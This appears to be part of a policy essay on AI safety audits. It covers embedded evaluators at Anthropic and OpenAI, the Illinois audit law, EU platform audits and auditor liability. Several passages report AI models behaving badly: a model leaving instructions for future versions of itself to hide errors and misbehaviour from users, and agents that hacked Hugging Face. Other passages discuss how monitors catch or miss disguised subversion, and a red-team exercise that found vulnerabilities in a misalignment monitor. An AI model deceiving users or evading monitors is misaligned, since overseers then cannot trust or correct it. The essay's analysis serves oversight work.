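OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checked none of its claims, so their work does not support treating the two reports as a single audited account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate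 key findings.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier so far, and its six staff there can also talk to Anthropic's employees much as a colleague working on alignment risk would.

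Reviews in the lowest tier are limited as evidence for outsiders because the company approves each publication. A reader who sees three favourable reviews cannot know whether a fourth was withheld. In the top tier, METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the contents.

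The mention of practices matters most here. The August team at OpenAI could not examine how the company ran its safeguards, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic could in principle follow a model through the release procedure, read the test results before the executive signs, and ask engineers what usually goes wrong. After several months they might be able to sign this:

> We worked inside the company with the tools its own risk assessors use. In our opinion, it followed its written release procedure for the models we examined, and its published risk report agrees with the internal evidence in all material respects. We did not see details of the models' architecture. We would probably not have discovered anything that managers kept from their own risk staff.

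This would be AAL-2, though its access to staff approaches AAL-3. The last sentence of the sample describes most of what separates it from AAL-3. Employee-level access is much better than a folder of selected documents, but a company can also hide things from its employees. At Wirecard, most staff presumably did not know that the business in Asia was invented. An AAL-3 team would need a way to check the company's computing power that does not depend on what employees know, as well as several accredited auditors and several years.

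The architecture exclusion is probably tolerable for most claims about procedure. It would matter for a claim about monitoring if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because these monitors read what the model writes.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank cannot remove its examiners, and they can order it to fix serious problems, while METR can only publish its findings. METR's staff may also come to like and trust the people they sit beside, a risk that bank regulators know well. Anthropic limits a related danger by having the six work under enforceable agreements that separate them from the rest of METR.

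METR has also been reviewing Anthropic's August risk report section by section. Its review of the misalignment section came in October, and its review of the automated research section followed on 5 November.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's work at OpenAI looks most like assurance because it starts from stated claims. The four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement, all concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on any of these models.

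| Claim | Best available evidence | Most that Apollo could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data, rewards, models saved at different stages of training | "We found no such incentive in the runs we sampled" |
| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | Apollo's own tests | "Our tests, which we describe, did not elicit it" |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and flagged behaviour | "We found no attempt in the agreed models and period" |
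| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Planted examples of subversive reasoning | A measured rate at which monitors caught them |

The two claims above depend heavily on the last one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model attempted subversion in internal use. If the monitoring would have caught an attempt 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2.4%. If it would have caught an attempt only half the time, the chance is still 11%. Apollo could estimate the catch rate by adding invented examples to the monitored records. If the monitors caught all 59 examples in such a test, the true miss rate for examples like those would probably be below 5%. Real subversion might look different, and a model that knows about the monitors has a reason to disguise it.

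METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities. Even an engagement this short can show that a monitor is fallible, but if the two had found nothing in three weeks, that would have been little evidence that the monitor was reliable.

The first claim may already be doubtful for one model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Depending on how Apollo defines subversion, that could require at least a qualified conclusion. But Apollo has access only to the claims, models and periods agreed before the work starts, so the case counts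 only if that agreement covers it. A clean report on the selected models would be accurate but could omit the model that most needed examining.

Apollo's four months inside OpenAI, with access to training records and partly trained models, bring its assessment close to AAL-2 for alignment claims about the selected models. It falls short because OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. An AAL-2 auditor interviews staff in several departments and compares what they say with the documents. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule stops these employees from speaking to the assessors privately, which is how hidden problems most often come out.

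### What a right to describe redactions is worth

Apollo negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It can say how a redaction affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them, and list questions it could not answer.

This is close to the way accountants report a scope limitation, but it covers two different losses of information. If OpenAI withholds a training record from Apollo, Apollo knows less, and an accountant in that position would have to qualify the conclusion or disclaim one. If Apollo sees the record and OpenAI then removes it from the report, only the reader's confidence falls. Accountants rarely publish their evidence, and readers accept this partly because regulators can inspect the auditor's files. Nobody does this for AI assessors. The closest arrangement is Transluce's plan to give an unredacted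 copy of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose directors are legitimate users of an assurance report but can hardly be considered sceptical outsiders.

Conversations with staff have a rule of their own. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Used fully, these rights would allow a conclusion such as:

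> In the internal use we examined, we found no attempt by the models to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI withheld the records of one deployment on security grounds and declined to attest to what employees told us about another, so we give no conclusion on either deployment.

Apollo's explanation of missing evidence could be useful to a customer. It is better than a clean report that doesn't mention its gaps, and better than what Anthropic's lowest tier allows. But accountants must modify their conclusion when evidence is missing, while Apollo is only permitted to explain. Apollo can also describe only the gaps it knows about. Under the attestation rule, asking OpenAI to confirm a statement tells OpenAI what somebody said, and with a short list of approved employees, OpenAI may easily guess who said it.

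Assessors can also decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that in February 2026 Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two months earlier, Apollo had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. An accountant who disclaimed an opinion would have to state the reason, which is often what a reader most needs.

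### OpenAI's other three assessors

Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations covers how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). This is a substantive question that few outsiders have had the material to answer. Transluce takes no payment. It can request more access during the review, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

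Transluce will test at least one internal model but may publish results only on released models. At most, it could therefore conclude publicly whether the selected evaluations missed behaviour that its own tests found in the released models it tried. That would be AAL-1 assurance with good documents. AAL-2 would require more time, among other things, and OpenAI and Transluce intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include how evaluation results feed into release decisions. For outsiders, the lack of published results on internal models is the larger gap, because the July attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

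METR will assess one training run at OpenAI and sets its own priorities within it. It can sample partly trained models, training records and monitoring records, and will look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It could then sign a statement that its search of this run found certain kinds of misbehaviour and not others. The statement would be AAL-1 in scope, because it covers one run, but METR would have AAL-2 access to that run. A broader assessment of the monitoring depends on a further agreement.

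Goodfire's work does not belong on the ladder of assurance levels because it is consulting, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It checks no claim and gives outsiders no conclusion to rely on, though Goodfire will publish what it learns, and the work may well do more for safety than some audits would. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. An accountant would want that disclosed before signing a report.

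### The dispute over employee-level access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the negotiation was happening at all, given the pledge. All three researchers had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face work, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give approved employees a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo.

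Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well. The most important point for assurance came from thezvi, who welcomed the work and the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

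OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Most of this is fair for a pilot, but the point about missing standards is weaker, because METR had already published a proposal for what such an assessment needs, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a company can grant much wider access.

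METR's October proposal describes how to find the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents through a broad survey of misalignment, including analysis of internal incidents. Mother Jones quotes the proposal's standard for access as "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have," including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR's scope there is narrower than in the proposal.

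Similarly, Apollo holds that a truly independent assessment needs all the relevant data, logs and documents, even where the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The article cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, who gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the company trained the model to pass that test.

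An assessment on METR's terms would come close to AAL-2 across a company's agents, and nearer to AAL-3 if it continued for years. But it would cover only what the models do. Someone would also have to examine the release records to find out whether the company tested all forty of its releases before an executive signed, and nobody has that job at OpenAI yet.

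## What level of assurance the laws ask for

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Nobody yet has this job at OpenAI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law doesn't specify a level of assurance, so auditors and developers will have to infer one from its wording.

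### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

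The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, justify material changes to the framework within 30 days, and regularly send the state's emergency agency summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The audit would therefore cover the release claim if the release procedure is part of the framework. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so on this wording the auditor need not check it. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

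The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the report must include:

- "a description of whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations
- "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed"

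The lead auditor signs to certify the results. These quotations come from the engrossed bill, which preceded the signed act, but Levi and colleagues' summary of the final law contains both key phrases, "substantially complied" and "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

### Whether the wording implies reasonable assurance

"Substantially complied" describes how well the company behaved, and the auditor must separately decide how sure to be about that. The amount of testing needed depends on both choices. In the example of the safeguard log, an auditor giving reasonable assurance with a tolerable error rate of 5% needed 59 records. An auditor who gave only limited assurance, but took "substantially" to mean 99% correct, would need 161. Two Illinois reports at the same level of assurance could therefore rest on very different amounts of work if their auditors interpreted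 "substantially" differently.

The best evidence for reasonable assurance is the phrase about auditing standards. American accountants call their rules for auditing company accounts "generally accepted auditing standards", and those rules require reasonable assurance. An accountant checking compliance with a law would normally use the attestation standards instead, but these also point to reasonable assurance. The American standard on reviews, AT-C 210, excludes compliance with laws, internal control and forecasts, at least in the version that the AICPA is now revising. An accountant working under it therefore could not offer limited assurance on the main parts of the Illinois report. The detailed assessment of controls also fits reasonable assurance better, because an auditor giving limited assurance may do little or no testing of controls.

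However, the auditor doesn't have to be an accountant. The act requires "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An AI evaluation organisation could meet that test without having used the accountants' standards, and could cite "best practices" in its own field, where most work so far has been closer to AAL-1. The legislature also used the word "description" where an accountant would expect "opinion" or "conclusion", so a list of factual findings with no assurance might satisfy the requirement.

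The laws are better read as asking for reasonable assurance if the auditor is an accountant, but the question is open for other auditors. The level of assurance would change the work on the release procedure much as it does in the plans for the release claim set out earlier. The table shows what else depends on the level.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Factual findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
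| Form of the result | "In our opinion, the developer substantially complied" | "Nothing came to our attention" to suggest otherwise | "For 39 of 40 models, the signature came first" |
| If the test logs are missing | Qualify or disclaim the conclusion | Possibly accept a plausible explanation | Report that the check was impossible |
| Preparation before 2028 | Build records and controls that an outsider can test | Be able to answer questions consistently | Agree a convenient list |

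The act has no provision for an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion. A developer that fails to have a third party perform the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. It is unclear whether a report that disclaims a conclusion counts as performing the audit, and this will matter most to companies with poor records.

None of the readings would make the auditor responsible for deciding whether a safety framework is good enough. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, expects AI audits to involve "evaluating and substantiating judgments about model safety and catastrophic risks". The Illinois act requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model. An auditor can confirm that this review took place, but the act does not require the auditor to repeat it. The framework must also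 describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, which might let an auditor check that description against the standards themselves.

### Other provisions on AI audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act cover the same group of developers. Cooley notes that neither requires independent audits of compliance.

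Under the Illinois act, a developer could comply with a future federal regime instead if, among other conditions, that regime required third-party audits with requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," those in Illinois. Since the act specifies no level of assurance, it would be hard to say whether a federal audit with limited assurance was equivalent. The provision also refers to audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois audit seems to leave out.

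Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The evaluators measure what a model can do and need not give an opinion on whether the company kept its commitments, so accountants' levels of assurance don't apply.

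The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by six technology companies, has a similar gap. It is voluntary and calls for an outside "auditor or evaluator" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a team to run tests, as OpenAI has done with Apollo and Transluce, without anyone having to sign an opinion.

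A level does appear in EU law on online platforms, which has already produced two rounds of audits.

### The rules for auditing large online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with obligations that range from publishing clear terms to managing risks to society. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives the details.

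The regulation defines a reasonable level of assurance as "high but not absolute" and requires the audit to last long enough to reach it on every obligation. Before starting work, the auditor must analyse the inherent, control and detection risks for each obligation, and must publish this analysis in the report. The auditor must also state the materiality threshold, meaning the error it was prepared to tolerate, and justify the size of any sample.

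An auditor's conclusion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. All three require reasonable assurance, so an auditor needs strong evidence to fail a platform as well as to pass it. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### What the auditors concluded

The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024 and another 23 in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms the reports cover.

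| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions barely distinguish one platform from another, because one failure among dozens of obligations is enough to make an opinion negative. *From regulation to reality*, in KPMG's magazine Compact, counted 18 negative reports in the first round, probably by including the two without an overall opinion. In the second round, X (formerly Twitter) had no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in much the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

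The percentages in the table leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists these for the first round. Its figures add up to 1,305 applicable obligations across the 19 services, and auditors declined to conclude on 110 of them, about 8%. The reason was a Commission investigation in 53 cases and a lack of evidence in the other 57, of which Booking.com and Zalando account for 48.

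Zornetta counts 39 findings of non-compliance, but the table also has 93 findings of "partly compliant", a category that the regulation does not contain. Together they make up 132 of the 1,195 obligations with a conclusion, or 11%, which matches KPMG's figure.

Some of these results show reasonable assurance working as intended. Zalando's auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data, got numbers that differed from its transparency report, and concluded that the report was wrong. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its report, and its auditors could not design another way to check the figures, so they gave no conclusion. Auditors giving limited assurance might have accepted LinkedIn's explanation of how it produced the figures.

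Wikipedia's results are harder to explain. In the first round it was the only service without a negative conclusion, and in the second it had the highest share of negative conclusions, although it kept the same auditor. KPMG's method may explain part of the change, since Wikipedia's auditor reported on whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each result to every obligation within the article. Still, such a large change makes the first result hard to trust.

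### The judgement-heavy articles

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are the closest match to an AI safety framework. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess the "systemic risks" from its service, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. Auditors must judge the substance of the platform's measures by analysing whether they are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

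*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 first-round reports on these articles. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers because the Commission was investigating them. Only X received any negative conclusions. Nearly every platform passed the easiest part, a duty to keep supporting documents for the risk assessment. The exception was X, whose auditor could not verify that the documents existed.

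Auditors reached most of these positive conclusions through procedural checks, confirming that a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out the extra assessment required before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. None of the three decided whether a particular feature should have triggered this assessment, which would have meant setting their own threshold.

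X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went further and reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks. X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their spread, and had counted this only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy also created risk. So an auditor can criticise the content of a risk assessment without an agreed benchmark, at least when the company has left out something obvious.

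In the second round, KPMG found that companies' methods for assessing risk had matured, but these articles still received one of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" conclusions. KPMG attributes this to the articles' broad and subjective wording and calls for more guidance.

### Criticism from researchers and silence from the Commission

Auditors' refusal to conclude on matters under investigation has drawn the sharpest criticism. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit. EY reasoned that it could not have enough evidence because the Commission might hold contrary evidence. Accountants disclaim a conclusion when they cannot get evidence they need, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work. Holznagel finds no basis for EY's approach in the DSA, and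 it's hard to see one. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had recommended the practice.

FTI was not following that advice when it criticised X. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Companies may have good reasons to change auditors, and many countries require them to, but BDO could be expected to say less than FTI.

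Holznagel also argues that auditors avoided interpreting the law. In Facebook's audit, EY copied the legal text as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel thinks the regulation allows auditors to use a company's measurements but not its reading of the law. The regulation is probably more lenient than that. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the rules), an auditor who finds a company compliant by the company's own benchmarks but has remarks about those benchmarks should give a "positive with comments" conclusion, which is still a pass.

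Auditors also narrowed their work by excluding algorithmic systems. EY's report on YouTube disclaims "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in the reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Recommendation algorithms are behind many of the risks in Articles 34 and 35, so a positive conclusion on those articles with this exclusion covers much less than it appears to.

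Zornetta attributes much of this to the required level of assurance. Auditors had to give reasonable assurance on complex systems without benchmarks or an agreed method, which Zornetta calls "an effectively impossible task". The figures support a milder claim, because auditors reached a conclusion on about 92% of obligations, and many of these, such as publishing a contact point, need no benchmark. Zornetta's description fits the articles that require more judgement much better. Even a definite conclusion could be doubtful. FTI, for example, found that X complied with a duty to give researchers access to public data, but the Commission preliminarily found that it did not.

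The Commission has made little public use of the audits. Under the regulation's first recital, audits are meant to "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision", and supervisors may take the results into account, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers, according to Albert, and it based its €120 million fine against X that month on its own legal findings. The Commission has been more helpful on criteria, publishing guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks, which auditors could then challenge. Because the guidelines are not binding, the article leaves open how far the third round of audits will apply them.

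### What the platform audits predict for Illinois

Illinois auditors will probably reach firm conclusions about dated, documented facts and check only the process behind a developer's judgements. They could establish that a developer published its framework and compared each model's test results with the framework's thresholds. If the framework sets a threshold at "significant" help with a weapon, most auditors will probably use the developer's definition of "significant", as EY used Facebook's definition of "timely".

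Gaps in records will be common in the first year. The platforms had prepared for years and had large compliance departments, yet auditors still lacked evidence for more than a third of Booking.com's obligations. An AI developer that wants an audit conclusion in 2028 needs to start keeping suitable records well before then. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit.

Most developers audited under the Illinois law will probably be found to have "substantially complied", the reverse of the overall results in Europe. One failure makes a DSA opinion negative, but a developer in Illinois can deviate from its framework and still get a favorable result. Readers will probably learn more from the list of material deviations. The DSA reports suggest that the list's usefulness will depend on how willing the auditor is to interpret the framework.

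Investigations could leave large gaps in an audit. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over alleged loss-of-control incidents, and an auditor who followed EY's approach might decline to reach a conclusion on the related parts of OpenAI's framework. The Illinois act neither allows nor forbids this. It also lets developers choose their auditors and does not limit changes, so a company that disliked a critical report could switch auditors, as X did.

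The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, and Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The reports should therefore be more useful to the state than the DSA audits have been to the Commission. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to prefer a less thorough auditor, and because the law sets no assurance level, they could easily ask for limited assurance.

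### Whether a law should fix the level

The platform audits are a good argument for writing the level into law. Because the regulation required reasonable assurance, auditors who lacked evidence had to say so, and the public learned that Zalando and Booking.com could not support many of their claims. If the law had left the level open, the companies could have bought limited assurance, and for some of those 57 gaps the auditors might have reported only that nothing had come to their attention. A fixed level matters most when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as it does in Illinois, because an auditor who insists on more work can lose the client to one who doesn't.

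The regulation set one level of assurance for these audits, so auditors needed equal confidence about whether a contact form exists and whether a platform has reduced the risks to public debate. They met this requirement on the second question by answering an easier one. During the drafting, at least one commentator urged the Commission to require only limited assurance. That might have produced more honest reports on Articles 34 and 35 but weaker ones on everything else, and it would not have supplied the missing criteria.

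Standard-setters can adapt the level of assurance to the claim and revise it as methods improve, which is difficult for a legislature. A statute that copied the AALs in January 2026 would have written into law what Brundage and colleagues call preliminary sketches. But no standard-setter has yet issued detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI safety. If Illinois waits for one, auditors and their clients will set the level in private contracts, which the act doesn't require them to publish. The EU regulation does require publication, which is how Holznagel found out that EY had agreed not to interpret the law.

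A law could instead set the assurance level for claims that can support one. Illinois could require reasonable assurance that a developer followed its written procedures and published accurate reports, and separately require an expert to assess, with reasons, whether the safeguards were adequate. It could also copy the EU's requirements to state a materiality threshold and justify sample sizes. These requirements would add little work, and they would let readers compare audits even if the auditors interpreted "substantially" differently.

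The state could consider this when the emergency agency reports to the governor and the legislature, which it must do every year from 1 January 2029. Those reports must include any updates the agency recommends to the act. The first audit reports should be available by then, and they will show which level auditors chose without being told which to use.

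## Liability and who will sign a high-assurance opinion

The lead auditor of an Illinois developer will have to sign the report and certify its results. If a clean report turns out to be wrong, the auditor may have to pay for the harm that follows. The amount and who can claim it depend mainly on rules that courts and legislators made for financial auditors.

An auditor can be liable to its client for careless work because their contract requires professional care. If the auditor carelessly misses an untested model and the developer that hired it loses money as a result, the developer can sue, although the contract may limit how much it can recover. Outsiders who relied on the report have no contract with the auditor, and courts have disagreed for almost a century about when such outsiders can recover their losses.

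### Outsiders who relied on a careless audit

The starting point in American law is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern, a rubber importer, at about $1.07 million, when the company was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger, and a jury could find that the auditors never checked the entry. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money because of the certificate and lost it. The auditors had supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares to them.

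Chief Judge Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit negligent but threw out the $187,576 verdict. If outsiders could sue for negligence, he wrote, a single blunder might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A merely careless auditor is therefore liable only to the client. Outsiders can sue for fraud, which includes claiming knowledge that the auditor does not have, and a jury may infer fraud from gross negligence.

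The court ordered a new trial on fraud partly because of the certificate's wording. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, and when an accountant states something false as a known fact, having believed it is no defense. A careless but sincere opinion is not fraud. By this reasoning, an AI auditor who writes "we verified that testers examined every model" takes a greater legal risk than one who begins "in our opinion".

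By 1992 most American courts had taken a middle course, based on section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, a careless auditor is liable to a limited group of people whom the auditor means to guide, or knows the client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. If the client tells the auditor it needs the report for a $50,000 loan, the lender can sue even if the auditor never learned the lender's name. But if the auditor agreed that only one named bank would see the report, other lenders cannot sue. An ordinary annual audit, done for no particular purpose, generally creates no duty to outsiders.

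The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) adopted this rule. The case concerned Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer and went bankrupt in 1983. Its auditor had given a clean opinion on accounts that showed a $69,000 profit for 1982. The investors' expert calculated a loss of more than $3 million and listed more than 40 deficiencies in the audit. A jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million, and the court reversed the award for three reasons:

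- The client prepares the accounts, but by the time investors sue, it is often bankrupt and the auditor is the only one left with money. The auditor could then pay far more than its share of the fault.
- Investors and lenders can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own audit or demanding better terms. The court called this "private ordering".
- Wider liability would probably not improve audits much, and auditors might avoid young industries in which many companies fail.

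The New Jersey Supreme Court had decided the other way in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), allowing claims by people who foreseeably received the accounts from the company for proper business purposes. It expected liability to make auditors more careful, and expected them to buy insurance and pass on the cost. The California court replied that nobody had shown it any data to support this.

In Britain the leading case is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when it had lost more than £400,000. According to e-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care because they did not know about Caparo or why it would use the accounts. According to SuperLawGH's summary, an auditor owes its duty to the company and to the shareholders as a body, so even existing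 shareholders cannot sue over further shares they buy.

The table applies these rules to two readers of a careless report on the release claim.

| Rule | An insurer that the auditor knows will rely on the report | A business customer who finds the report online |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Can sue only if the auditor's own conduct, such as direct meetings, linked it to the insurer | Cannot sue |
| Restatement and California | Can sue | Cannot sue |
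| New Jersey (1983) | Can sue | Can perhaps sue, if the developer supplied the report for business purposes |
| Britain | Can probably sue | Cannot sue |

All of these people lost money. Cardozo distinguished the auditor's words from the release of a physical force, such as a dangerous car. Some courts have let physically injured people sue those who vouched for safety. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it.

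No court appears to have decided whether an AI auditor is more like an accountant or an aircraft inspector. The answer could matter more than the choice between New York's rule and California's, because if the auditor is like an inspector, people injured by a model might be able to sue without having read the report.

### Securities law and Rule 436

American securities law gives investors further claims, which do not depend on whom the auditor had in mind. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, people who bought or sold a security can sue an auditor for fraud or gross negligence. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter because investors don't have to prove carelessness. It covers the registration statement, the document that a company files before it sells securities to the public. Experts who agree to be named as having certified part of that document are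 liable if that part is materially false, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. Investors' damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' liability under section 10(b). Suppose investors lose $100 million, a court finds the auditor 10% at fault, and the company is bankrupt. Before the act, the auditor could have had to pay the whole $100 million. Now, unless it knowingly broke the law, it pays $10 million plus at most $5 million towards the share the company cannot pay, though it may owe more to some small investors. This limit does not apply to auditors sued under section 11, who can still be liable for the whole loss caused by the part they certified.

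Section 11 liability also depends on the level of assurance. Accountants audit a company's annual accounts and often review its interim ones, and a review gives limited assurance. Under Rule 436 (*Consents required in special cases*, Code of Federal Regulations), a review report on interim figures does not count as an expert's part of the registration statement, provided it states that a review is substantially less in scope than an audit. The same firm can therefore sign two reports in one prospectus and face expert liability for only one of them, though it can still face fraud claims over both.

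When auditors face less liability for limited assurance, the duty to investigate moves to someone else. According to a legal training handout from PLI, underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) may rely on audited figures unless they have reason to doubt them, but must investigate interim figures themselves if they want a defence. Legislators could do the same for AI by reducing an auditor's liability for limited assurance only if someone else, such as the developer's board, had to investigate.

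Rule 436 also has an exemption for mining experts. They may rely on the mining company for some matters outside their expertise, such as legal questions, and do not bear expert liability for the company's description of those matters. An AI assessor who has to accept the developer's word about model architecture is in a similar position.

### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

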